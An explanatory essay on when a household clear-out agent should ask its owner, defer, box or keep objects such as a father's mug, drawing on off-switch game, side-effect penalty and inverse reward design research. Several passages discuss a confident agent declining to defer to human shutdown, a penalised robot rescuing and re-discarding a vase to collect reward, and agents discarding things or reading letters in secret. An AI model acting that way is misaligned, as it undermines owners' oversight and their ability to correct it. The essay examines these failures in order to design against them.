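*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that deferring to a person can serve a machine's own goal if the machine is uncertain about what the person wants. In the game, a robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U, the plan's value to them. Switching off is worth 0.

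Suppose the person stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Waiting then can't do any harm, because good plans go ahead and bad ones don't. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, waiting gains

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

If the agent plans to throw away the old mug, U is 2 with probability 0.98 and −500 with probability 0.02. Δ is the smaller of (1 − p)b = 1.96 and pL = 10, so it is 1.96. Waiting doesn't reduce utility in this game, but if each question reduced it by c, the agent should ask whenever Δ is greater than c, which combines the two conditions for asking into one.

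The formula also shows why uncertainty matters. If the agent is certain that the owner doesn't value the mug, pL is zero and so is Δ. If it also believes that the owner sometimes answers wrongly, it expects deferring to make things worse, because the owner might overrule a decision it considers correct. An agent whose reward function leaves out mementos is in this position with every memento in the house.

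Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result depends on several assumptions, and a home may not satisfy them all. The person has to be reasonably good at judging the plan. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For adults, it assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The person lets a plan go ahead with probability

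1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 1, an owner would release an unwanted mug 88% of the time and would practically never release one whose loss would cost them 500.

That fairly describes someone who knows which mug is which and is unsure whether to bother. But an owner who mistakes their father's mug for the supermarket one will let it go just as readily however precious it is, so a high L doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

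For much of this analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve. The mug doesn't fit that assumption, because a small gain is likely but a large loss is possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumption and proved that, for any pattern of beliefs and human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

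### What the owner can't see

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows which system the code was written for. Old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new. New code loses 5 points on the old system, because it crashes the computer, and gains 5 on the new. All four combinations are equally likely.

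If the agent always asks whether to run the code, the user's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, which earns an average of 1 point. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off with an agent that sometimes doesn't ask.

An owner in another room is in a similar position when an agent asks, "Can I throw out a chipped mug?" They know that their father's mug is precious, but not that it is the one the agent is holding. Garber and colleagues proved that an agent can always leave the decision to a rational person if it can pass on everything it has observed. The agent can pass on much of this by sending a photograph of the mug in its usual place. Garber and colleagues also found that a little communication can lead an optimal agent to defer less than it would with none.

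Asking questions carries no penalty in either game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a penalty for each message, and a robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 imperfect choices. Robots that kept only their best estimate never deferred, but robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes did. A household agent should therefore store a probability for each object, not just a label such as "rubbish".

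Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise messages. The same advice applies at home. If an owner snaps at the agent whenever it asks something, and this doubles c from 1 to 2, the agent will throw away objects with a p between 0.2% and 0.4% instead of asking about them.

Designers can't solve these problems by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. An agent that gave every object a 2% chance of being precious would ask about each empty juice bottle.

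### Questions that could change the plan

An agent can skip any question whose answer wouldn't affect what it does. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The others all involve opening a door, and the faster ones also involve moving one of two boxes, which may contain something fragile. Only the user knows what is in the boxes. The robot treats anything it is unsure about as forbidden until the user gives permission.

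The robot works out its best route for every possible set of answers. None of these routes involves a third box near the wall, so the robot never needs to ask about it. The robot also has no reason to ask about the other two boxes if the user won't let it open the door.

Sometimes the robot may interrupt only once, to ask about a limited number of things. For each set of questions it could ask, it considers the possible answers and calculates how much worse its route could be than if it had asked a different set. This shortfall is called regret, and the robot chooses the set whose largest possible regret is smallest. In 1,500 simulated trials, each with ten carpets in random places, this method found the best questions and was faster than checking every combination. A simpler method that added one question at a time did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but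 did worse in comparison as that number grew.

This approach works well when removing objects is only a means to something else. An agent making room for a kettle doesn't have to ask about the mugs if the kettle fits between them. The approach helps less with a clear-out, where almost every answer matters because the agent would remove almost every object if it had permission.

The order of the questions can matter too. The same researchers' *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) considers a robot that has no acceptable plan yet and must find one or establish that none exists. In a household version of one of its examples, an agent has to fit a cot into a spare room. Both possible layouts require getting rid of a desk, and one also requires getting rid of a trunk, the other a bookcase. The agent estimates a 50% chance of permission for the desk and 60%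 for each of the others. If it starts with the trunk because the owner is more likely to agree, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the desk, it needs only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both layouts at once.

An agent that treats everything unknown as forbidden in effect sets L to infinity. It would have to ask even about the juice bottle, unless the owner had given it general permission to throw out empty packaging. General permissions save many questions, but this one would also let the agent throw out a wrapper that somebody had kept from a first date.

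### Asking when a guess is unreliable

All these calculations need a reliable p, and a language model's stated confidence may not be reliable. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns confidence scores into a list of plausible answers with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applied it to robots that plan with language models, so that a robot would seek confirmation when it was too uncertain. Successors include *Introspective Planning* (2024), which tries to match a robot's uncertainty to the ambiguity of its task, and LBAP (2025), which uses Bayesian inference for the same purpose.

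Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask who owns an object. For each object, GPT-4o gives every household member a score from 0 to 1, based on their roles and jobs, who has used the object, and what is known about nearby and similar objects. The researchers used objects with known owners to set a cutoff that a true owner should pass at least 80% of the time. Everyone who scores above the cutoff is listed as a possible owner. When the scores leave too much doubt, the robot asks a question that names one or two likely owners and includes "someone else" as an option.

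In a simulated home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects, the system identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of the objects after about 28 questions. Without questions, it got 57.4% right. An earlier system got 67.4% right after about 20 questions.

The high accuracy seems to come mostly from users' answers to the robot's questions. When Hashimoto and colleagues withheld the record of who had used what, accuracy stayed at 98.8% and the number of questions rose only to about 33. The robot was asking nearly one question per object, and at that rate it would need to ask more than 800 in a home with 1,000 objects. It also made some mistakes by generalising from one object to others. For example, it decided that the son's cup belonged to his mother because its guesses about related objects reinforced each other.

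To protect mementos with the same method, designers would have to set the cutoff using valued objects alone. The owner of the invented home values only 5% of the objects, so an agent could easily meet an 80% guarantee there while missing every memento. To guarantee that the agent recognised 99% of valued objects as possibly valued, designers would need at least 99 examples of such objects from real owners, and the guarantee would hold only for homes similar to those the examples came from.

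### Eighteen people and a pair of smart glasses

Ownership questions have short answers, but *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied broader questions about people's belongings and when people prefer to answer them. Its system uses smart glasses to share the wearer's view with a robot. A language model lists what the robot would need to know to help with an object and removes anything the wearer has already explained. It scores each remaining unknown from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the wearer is doing and from 0 to 2 for later usefulness, multiplies the two scores, and asks about the unknown with the highest result. For example, when somebody drinks from a cup, it might ask what they usually drink from it.

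Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. Each person did three rounds of five objects. In one round they told the robot whatever they thought it should know, in another the robot asked questions after they had finished, and in another it asked while they tidied. The table shows their average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more effort or disruption.

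| Burden | Person volunteers | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The clearest result is that questions from the robot spared people the work of deciding what to teach it. The finding about recall comes from only one questionnaire item. The evidence that questions during tidying were more disruptive is weak, because the three conditions did not differ significantly overall. Eleven people preferred questions during tidying, five preferred to answer afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer information.

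Hu and colleagues did not measure how much the robot learned or whether what it learned was correct, so a system that people found pleasant may still have recorded many of their answers wrongly. Participants also only imagined owning the objects, which came from the laboratory, so we can't tell how people would feel about answering questions on a dead parent's belongings, or how often such questions would reveal a real attachment.

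The scoring system would also overlook many keepsakes. If nobody is using an object, its relevance score is 0, and so is the product. The agent would never ask about the brooch in the safety deposit box. An agent that disposes of things should ask because it is about to remove an object, whether or not anybody is using it.

One participant said they would never have thought to explain what their laptop was for if the robot hadn't asked. When the robot didn't ask about something, another participant couldn't tell whether it didn't need the information or had overlooked it. This uncertainty could be dangerous in a clear-out, because an owner who gets thoughtful questions about some objects may assume that the agent will ask about everything important, and stop mentioning things themselves.

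### Asking where the mug came from

"Shall I keep this or throw it out?" is quick to answer, but an owner can answer it without thinking about the object. "Where did this come from?" makes them think about the object's history, which the agent can't see. On the home tours, people who at first denied having digital mementos remembered them as they talked, so a question about history may well lower e. This is a plausible guess, because none of the studies of robots that ask questions has compared the two wordings.

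The owner's answer can also help with other decisions if it says more than "keep," which would protect only the mug. If the owner says, "That was Dad's, and so was the stepladder," the agent learns about two objects from one question. If they say, "My sister gave it to me to look after," it learns that the sister should also have a say.

The agent can't decide what to do with an object from its history alone, since the father's washing-up brush has a history too. It should therefore also ask what the owner wants, unless the owner's answer about the object's history already makes that obvious. It could say, "I found these two mugs at the back of the shelf. Did either of them belong to someone, and are you happy for me to throw them out?"

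The owner should see the objects while answering. A good photograph may not be enough to tell two identical mugs apart, so the owner may need to pick them up or see exactly where each one stood. If the owner answers "the one on the left", the agent has to keep track of the mugs, because that answer won't identify the right one after somebody has washed both.

Some EgoAsk participants found it easier to answer with the object in their hands, and one went back to the table to look at an object before replying. Another preferred to answer "afterwards, in a comfortable place". An agent could reasonably ask straight away about something the owner is already holding and save other questions for a quiet moment. It should check that a saved question still makes sense before asking it, because one participant had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first.

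### One mug or a whole box

The asking rule treats each question separately, which would be impractical in a real home. The invented home contains 925 ordinary-looking objects, each with about a 2.7% chance of being valued. With c = 1, asking is the best choice for each one, so the agent would ask 925 questions.

No owner would tolerate that, because the hundredth question of the day is far more annoying than the first. Suppose c rises by 0.1 with each question asked on the same day. The agent should then stop after ten questions a day, and would take about three months to get through the house. Tired owners may also answer carelessly, which would raise e too.

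If the agent can ask only ten questions a day, it should start with the objects whose removal would help most. It would otherwise leave most ordinary-looking objects alone, so asking about them is useful mainly because it may allow the agent to clear them. The agent should ask about a broken exercise bike that blocks the hall before it asks about a mug at the back of a cupboard.

Asking about a group of objects can save much more effort. If a box holds ten objects, each with a 2% chance of being valued, ten separate questions would score 9.6 in total. The agent could instead show the owner the contents, ask whether anything in the box matters to them, and keep the whole box if the answer is yes. There is an 82% chance that nothing in it matters to them, so this single question scores about 15.3.

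People may look less carefully at a box than at an object in their hand. If the owner overlooked a precious object in more than about 6% of the boxes that held one, asking ten separate questions would be better, provided the owner answered those without mistakes.

How the agent groups objects matters too. Zhang, Durfee and Singh suggested that if a robot knows the answer is the same for every box in a room, it needs to ask about only one. But the answer may differ between objects of the same kind. An owner who hears "Can I throw out the chipped mugs?" may think only of the supermarket ones and say yes. "Can I throw out what's left from your last office?" is safer because it groups objects by their history, although they could still include a leaving present.

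### Attachments that appear when somebody asks

Some owners will discover that they care about an object only when the agent asks about it. The question may have reminded them of an attachment they already had, created a new one, or made them feel that a decent person ought to keep an object such as their father's mug. An agent can't easily tell these cases apart, and often the owner can't either.

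Questions that always prompt a story could lead the owner to keep things they don't want. Keeping one unwanted mug does little harm, but over hundreds of objects the owner could be left with a house they can't clear. The agent could ask again some weeks later about things the owner was obviously reluctant to keep, and should make clear that changing their mind is fine.

A harder objection is that the owner might never have missed the mug, and would have had a clearer shelf and no regrets if nobody had mentioned it. But an agent that ignored losses owners don't notice would have a reason to discard things quietly instead of asking. It would also be relying on a prediction that the owner will never look for the mug, which it can't check until the mug has gone. Most owners would probably rather be asked, even if the question occasionally makes them sentimental about something they had forgotten.

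Answers can also become outdated. Mina would have let her mother-in-law's furniture go one year and refused the next. An old "keep" is fairly safe to rely on, but permission to discard something should expire, especially after a death, a separation or a move. The agent should record who gave each answer, when, and about which object, and let that person change it.

Owners can correct a record only if they know what it contains. When the EgoAsk robot told one participant that it had remembered their answer, the participant wondered what exactly it had remembered. Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot repeat the fact it has stored, including any qualification such as "usually", and offer a way to undo it. For the father's mug, the robot might say, "I'll never throw out the mug with the chip near the handle without asking you."

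### What the answers reveal

An agent that asks good questions will gradually compile a record that photographs of the objects could not provide: the people its owner has lost, the relationships that ended and the objects that would hurt most to lose. A hostile former partner could use the record to choose what to destroy, and a company could use it to sell things to a grieving owner. One EgoAsk participant wanted the robot to process such information locally and not upload it to a company's databases.

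The agent often doesn't need to keep the owner's full explanation of why an object matters. For the father's mug, it could store only "do not discard without asking" and delete the reason. It would then have less information for judging whether his stepladder might matter too, so it would have to ask more questions later. Owners should be able to decide how much the agent keeps from each answer, since someone may be happy to discuss a holiday souvenir but not a box of letters.

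If the owner deletes the story behind an object, the agent should still protect the object. When the owner erases what they said about their father, the agent shouldn't go back to treating the mug as a chipped cup with a 2% chance of mattering. It can keep the instruction without the explanation, unless the owner withdraws the instruction too.

The agent should also leave it to the owner to tell other members of the household why an object matters to her. If someone asks why the agent left an old scarf in the wardrobe, it could reply that the owner asked it to leave the scarf alone, without adding that the scarf belonged to her first husband.

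An agent could work out what matters without asking, by reading the letters in the box or listening to conversations. The asking rule would favour this if c counted only the time an owner spends answering, because secret observation takes none of it. Designers therefore have to include the intrusion in c. A direct question at least lets the owner decide how much to say, and they can answer, "Leave that one alone," without giving a reason.

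## What should the agent do when nobody can answer, or the household disagrees?

When the agent reaches the shelf with the two mugs, the owner may be asleep, abroad, in hospital or dead. Or the owner may want a clear shelf while their sister wants the mug. In either case, the agent has several options besides throwing a mug away.

### Leave it, move it or box it

If the agent leaves an object where it is, the only downside is an unfinished task. This is usually the best choice for a mug on a shelf, but less often for a box that blocks a hallway. The agent can move the box and record where it was. If it has to move several mugs, it should photograph the shelf and put a removable label on each mug, because a photograph alone wouldn't show later which mug had stood on the left.

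Moving an object can still do harm, even when nothing is lost or damaged. The Chicago widow attended to her late husband's shaving kit in the bathroom every day for 25 years. An agent that packed the kit carefully into a labelled box would have broken that routine.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for fully reversing a software agent's action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state on its own, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Moving a mug to a cupboard meets all three conditions, but giving it to a charity shop fails the second and third, however good the agent's photographs are.

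Putting things back can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored files from saved copies, they erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime. A method that merged the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and it did not merge them when they overlapped. If the owner has since put a plant where the mugs stood, the agent shouldn't remove the plant to recreate the arrangement in its photograph.

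The agent should report every object it moves, even when it could easily put the object back. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that software agents acted more readily when they could undo an action, and disclosed little about those actions. An owner who can't find a mug may assume the agent threw it out.

### How much a holding box helps

The agent could also put an object in a box for a set time and discard it if nobody asks for it. As in the asking rule, let p be the probability that the owner values the object and L the loss if the agent discards it. Let q be the probability that the owner misses a valued object in time, and s the cost of holding it. Discarding at once has an expected loss of pL. Holding first reduces this to p(1 − q)L but costs s, so it beats discarding at once when

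pqL > s

For the old mug, p is 0.02 and L is 500. If q is 0.5 and s is 1, then pqL is 5, and holding the mug is clearly better than discarding it but still worse than keeping it. The expected benefit of clearing it is 1.96. Subtracting the remaining expected loss of 5 and another 1 for the box gives −4.04, whereas keeping the mug scores 0. Holding beats keeping only if q is above about 90%.

The holding rule works worst for things people stored away years ago, because q is lowest for them. Suppose the owner looks in the loft about once every ten years, and the agent holds objects for six months. The chance that the owner looks in time is about 5%, so pqL falls to 0.5. Under the rule, the agent should now discard the mug at once, although it is as likely to be precious as before. The box now gives it almost no protection, which is a reason to leave the mug in the loft.

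The agent can raise q by showing the owner the contents of the box before the time runs out. The owner then only has to recognise a valued object, rather than notice that it is missing. The agent shouldn't treat silence as permission, because the owner may not have seen the message.

The International OCD Foundation's *Information for Professional Organizers* similarly recommends sorting a client's things into "keep", "discard" and "unsure", and discussing the last pile. It also warns about churning, which the Sefton Safeguarding Adults Partnership Board describes as moving things from one part of a home to another without ever discarding them. A household agent could churn without tiring, but limiting it to one box at a time and setting a date to go through the contents together would prevent this.

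A mug can wait for months, but some objects, such as a bag of spoiled meat, can't wait for that date. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, AI models intervened wrongly more often than they failed to intervene, though one model frequently did nothing when it should have acted. *HomeLoop* concludes that agents must weigh the evidence for intervening against the consequences of delay.

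### A penalty for closing off possibilities

Several AI researchers have looked for a general form of caution that works even if an agent knows nothing about what people value. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to avoid breaking a vase on its way across a room but still break eggs for an omelette. They subtracted a penalty from the task reward rather than banning all irreversible actions, since a ban would rule out the omelette. The agent would then do something irreversible only if the task made it worthwhile.

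Their penalty measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) · Σ max(R₀(x) − R(x), 0), over all N states x

R₀(x) is how easily the agent could have reached state x if it had done nothing, and R(x) is how easily it can reach x now. In the simplest version, each is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

If each mug can be on the shelf, in the cupboard or gone for good, there are nine possible states. Moving both mugs to the cupboard rules out none of them. Binning one rules out six, for a penalty of 0.67, and binning both rules out eight, for a penalty of 0.89. In the toy example at the start, moving both mugs scored 4.8, binning only the supermarket one scored 4.9 and binning both scored 5. After the penalty, the scores are 4.8, 4.23 and 4.11. Moving both mugs now scores highest, so the agent puts them in the cupboard and the father's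 mug is kept.

If the mugs were two empty juice bottles, all the numbers would stay the same, so the agent would put both bottles in the cupboard too. If the designer lowered the penalty's multiplier below about 0.22, the agent would throw out the bottles, but it would also throw out both mugs. The omelette example doesn't have this problem because people want an omelette much more than they want whole eggs. Clearing away a bottle is worth about as much as clearing away a mug, so no single multiplier would make the agent throw out the bottles and keep the mugs.

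This penalty can't tell the two mugs apart any more than a penalty on change itself can, because binning either mug incurs the same penalty. An agent that describes states by their appearance and can order a new mug from the supermarket could do even worse, by binning the father's mug, buying an identical one and counting the original state as restored.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. A large enough weight on states that include the father's mug would protect it without protecting the bottles, but somebody would first have to tell the agent which mug was his.

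### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. The agent has a main task and a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't trying to achieve. Before each action, it compares how well it could pursue each of these goals after the action and after doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

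Qᵢ is the best total reward the agent could expect on goal i. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoided being switched off would become better able to pursue nearly every goal.

The auxiliary goals could be random. Breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one. As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five small grid worlds tested, while an earlier version of relative reachability did so in three.

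But random goals don't help with the two mugs. Losing either one would interfere equally with goals such as serving coffee to two guests or keeping pens tidy. A random goal that favoured one mug would be as likely to favour the supermarket mug as the father's. The agent would need a goal such as "bring the owner the mug their father used", and a designer who could write that goal would already know which mug to protect.

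Both papers also show how a badly chosen comparison can produce strange behaviour. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for rescuing things thrown away by mistake, but penalised when the present differs from what would have happened if nobody had switched it on. Without the robot, a discarded vase would be gone, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The robot may therefore rescue the vase, collect the reward and throw the vase away again. A robot that compares the present with the day it arrived might instead take the supermarket mug out of the bin after the owner had deliberately put it there. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems in the grid worlds, although the agent must also predict delayed effects, such as the arrival of the bin lorry.

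### Treating an instruction as evidence

In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with only grass and dirt in mind, but the robot then encounters lava. If it follows the function literally, it may drive straight across the lava.

Their robot treats the formula as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose a formula if it led to good results in the places she had in mind:

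P(formula | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true reward earned in those places)

Suppose Alice writes a reward formula for a robot with certain places in mind, none of which contain lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot can't infer how bad Alice thinks lava is. It considers a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence and chooses the plan with the best worst-case score. In the experiments, a robot that planned this way drove into lava much less often than one that took the formula literally.

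This method can let an agent take out the rubbish. If the designer tested the agent on empty juice bottles, it has good evidence that people want them thrown away. It would leave unfamiliar things alone, such as a jar of ashes. But the father's mug looks like every other mug. If the test kitchens were full of chipped mugs that nobody wanted, the agent would be confident that it could throw this one away.

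Lava looks unusual, and the robot avoided it even without a feature for lava, as long as it worked from raw sensor readings. It did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. A household agent that starts by labelling everything "mug" or "bottle" could similarly discard the few visual clues it has. Even if it had a feature for mementos and had never encountered one in testing, it would only learn to avoid losing a memento. It couldn't tell which mug was the memento, so it would protect both.

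Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' "giant pot of gold". A household agent might refuse to touch a new kind of food packaging. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using their method well would depend on asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) introduced a version that does this. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning. The method is also limited because it assumes that the original formula was right for the places where the designer tested it, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out. If a keepsake was lost in a test kitchen and nobody noticed, the agent will repeat the mistake.

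### What became of these methods

Researchers tested all three methods in small simulated worlds, and the methods have influenced today's agents mainly through their ideas. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as background to its work on software agents. It trained models on examples of what not to do, but none learned to ask when an instruction could refer to more than one contact. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced Turner's auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusted the agent's caution after each observed mistake. In a home, that adjustment would work poorly for things in the loft, because an agent that never hears about its mistakes there would gradually become less cautious.

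Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 software tools by how far people can reverse their effects. The labelling was partly a matter of judgement. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI model, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were more cautious. A list for household actions would be shorter, and "put in the cupboard" and "put out for collection" would be easy to label. But such a list would protect the bottle and the mug equally, so the agent would still need an estimate of p for each object.

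*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) focuses on people's options rather than the agent's. In one version, a robot must prevent people's combined power from falling in the long run. This makes more sense for keepsakes, because the owner loses something when their father's mug is gone. But a combined total can hide a conflict, since one person may gain a study from a clear-out in which another loses everything their mother left them.

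### "That's mine!"

When people stop a robot, it can learn something about whose things it may touch. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) gives the example of a robot that picks up a seemingly unused mug to take it to the sink. Somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn that the mug is Casey's and that this is why it shouldn't pick it up.

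Their system stores a probability that each person owns each object. It also learns general rules from examples, such as "never throw away anything that somebody owns", and uses them to work out who owns what:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that somebody owns a mug, and its only rule forbids throwing away owned things. If somebody stops it from binning the mug, its estimate rises to 100%, since it has no other rule that would forbid this. The person may have stopped it because the mug was their father's. The robot can't consider that explanation, because its rules refer only to owners and to things it can easily perceive, such as colour and position.

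The system can store exceptions for individual objects. For example, a robot might have permission to handle everything Blake owns except a favourite pencil. One reprimand about the father's mug could protect it in the same way, but the robot would have no reason to hesitate over his stepladder.

In a simulation with 20 blocks, the system had to throw away everything that the rules allowed. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed it could throw away everything. The system learned quickly from very little information, but a teacher corrected every mistake, and nobody would be there to do that in an empty house.

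Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot. After one user had claimed an object, a second user told the robot to throw it away, and the robot refused and apologised. When the second user claimed to be the only owner and repeated the command, the robot threw the object away. A household agent should need more than a rival claim and a repeated command before it destroys something another person has claimed.

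Even a true claim wouldn't settle who cares about the object. In their review of what household robots need to learn, Hu and colleagues list emotional value separately from ownership. Hashimoto and colleagues also distinguish legal ownership from psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, which can grow as people control an object, get to know it and put effort into it. A tenant who has tended the landlord's roses for twenty years may feel that the roses are theirs. Someone can also treasure an object without feeling that it is theirs, like the sister who would never claim the father's mug but would be heartbroken to find it in the bin.

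The agent should therefore estimate the chance that anybody values an object. Suppose four people live in a house, and each independently has a 2% chance of valuing an old mug. The chance that at least one of them does is 7.8%. If the owner says it can go, there is still a 5.9% chance that someone else would mind. With L = 500 for each of them, the expected loss is about 29, far more than the benefit of 2 from clearing the mug. Asking all four separately would impose a total burden of 4, which is also more than the benefit. The agent should leave the mug alone unless it can ask everyone with little disruption, for instance by posting a photograph in the family's group chat and waiting for all of them to reply.

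### When two people want different things

Most research on personalising robots assumes a single user, according to Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their method lets a robot weigh reasons from several people, and their example is a disagreement between a caregiver and the person receiving care. Each option starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1. The robot adds up the strengths of the reasons that support the option and subtracts those that count against it, to get a total E. The option's final strength is

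τ + (1 − τ) · E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive
τ − τ · E²/(1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Suppose a couple disagree about an armchair. One partner wants it gone because the springs are broken, a reason with a strength of 0.4. The other wants to keep it because it was their grandmother's, a reason with a strength of 0.9. If both options start at 0.5, keeping the chair ends at 0.6 and discarding it at 0.4. But if that second reason has a strength of only 0.3, discarding scores higher, by 0.505 to 0.495.

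The method lets the couple see which reasons decided the matter. But the result depends on who sets the scores, and the higher score wins however small the difference. That may be acceptable for choosing which room to clean first, but not for discarding an armchair that nobody can get back. The agent should require agreement before it does that.

When the household disagrees about an object, the agent would do better to let anyone put a hold on it, tell the others, and leave them to talk than to obey the latest instruction, which would let whoever spoke last decide. Since people give up nothing by requesting a hold, a reluctant partner could request them for things all over the house. The agent could suggest that whoever wants to keep something finds room for it among their own things, though this wouldn't help much with an armchair in a small flat.

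Children often care most about things that their parents have the authority to throw away. A parent who asks the agent to clear out old soft toys may not know that their daughter still sleeps with one of them, so the agent should mention this before it does anything. Her parents will sometimes have to overrule her, since she may also object to losing every broken crayon, but they will know which toy she takes to bed when they decide. If the boxes in the loft belong to a grown child who has moved out, the agent should ask the parents to contact them.

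### After a death

A death can suddenly change an object's value, and the person who knew the most about the object can no longer be asked. An executor may have the legal authority to empty the house without knowing that a niece would treasure a cracked mixing bowl. The agent shouldn't rely on instructions from before the death to discard anything except food and obvious waste. It should offer to photograph each room before anyone moves anything, because where things were may help relatives work out what mattered.

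The order of work also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should hold back when unsure, points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction. If the agent recycles a pile of old letters on the first day, the family may lose their only explanation for a key that turns up on the third day.

After someone dies, the family may have to empty a rented flat by the end of the month, so the agent can't always wait. It could give the relatives a list of the objects the person had asked it to protect, and move anything it is unsure about into storage. It should leave out the reasons unless the person had agreed to share them, since the list may include letters from someone the family has never heard of.

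### When the owner has dementia

A person with dementia may be unable to manage a bank account and still know which mug was their husband's. Plymouth City Council's *Self-neglect policy guidance* reflects this in its advice on hoarding, which says that an assessment of someone's mental capacity must concern a specific decision at a specific time. If the person can't make that decision, there should be a formal decision about their best interests, involving the person, the professionals and anyone with an interest in the person's welfare, such as relatives.

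A household agent shouldn't make that assessment itself. But it can accept a "keep" at any time, and respond to a "throw it out" by setting the object aside and asking again on another day, because wrongly throwing something out can harm the owner far more than wrongly keeping it. If the answers differ, the agent should keep the object and tell whoever helps the owner with such decisions.

A confused owner may also put a wedding ring in the kitchen bin. An agent that checks the rubbish and retrieves things from it would help this owner, although it would be maddening in most other homes. The family could ask for this checking, ideally while the owner can still agree to it.

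### When an owner wants to keep everything

People who hoard can answer the agent, but they will nearly always say "keep". Sefton Safeguarding Adults Partnership Board notes that they can typically make decisions about other matters. Hounslow Council's *Hoarding Protocol* warns that any attempt to discard their things can cause anything from mild anxiety to a panic attack, and that hoarding may begin after a bereavement. If the agent applied the asking rule to one object at a time, it would keep almost everything, and the home might become dangerous.

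Care workers face the same conflict. North East Lincolnshire Council's *Hoarding Protocol 2025* (2025) describes a balance between providing care and respecting an adult's right to live without "undue or disproportionate interference". Forced clean-outs can do lasting harm, so an agent that secretly threw away a few newspapers each night would be interfering in one of the worst ways, even if the owner never noticed.

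The agent can often reduce the danger without discarding anything. For example, it can move papers off a heater and tell the owner where it put them. The agent and the owner can also agree in advance which route to the front door should stay clear and what the agent may do if something blocks it. Once there is nowhere safe to move things, the owner needs help from people, and the agent should say so plainly and offer to contact someone the owner trusts.
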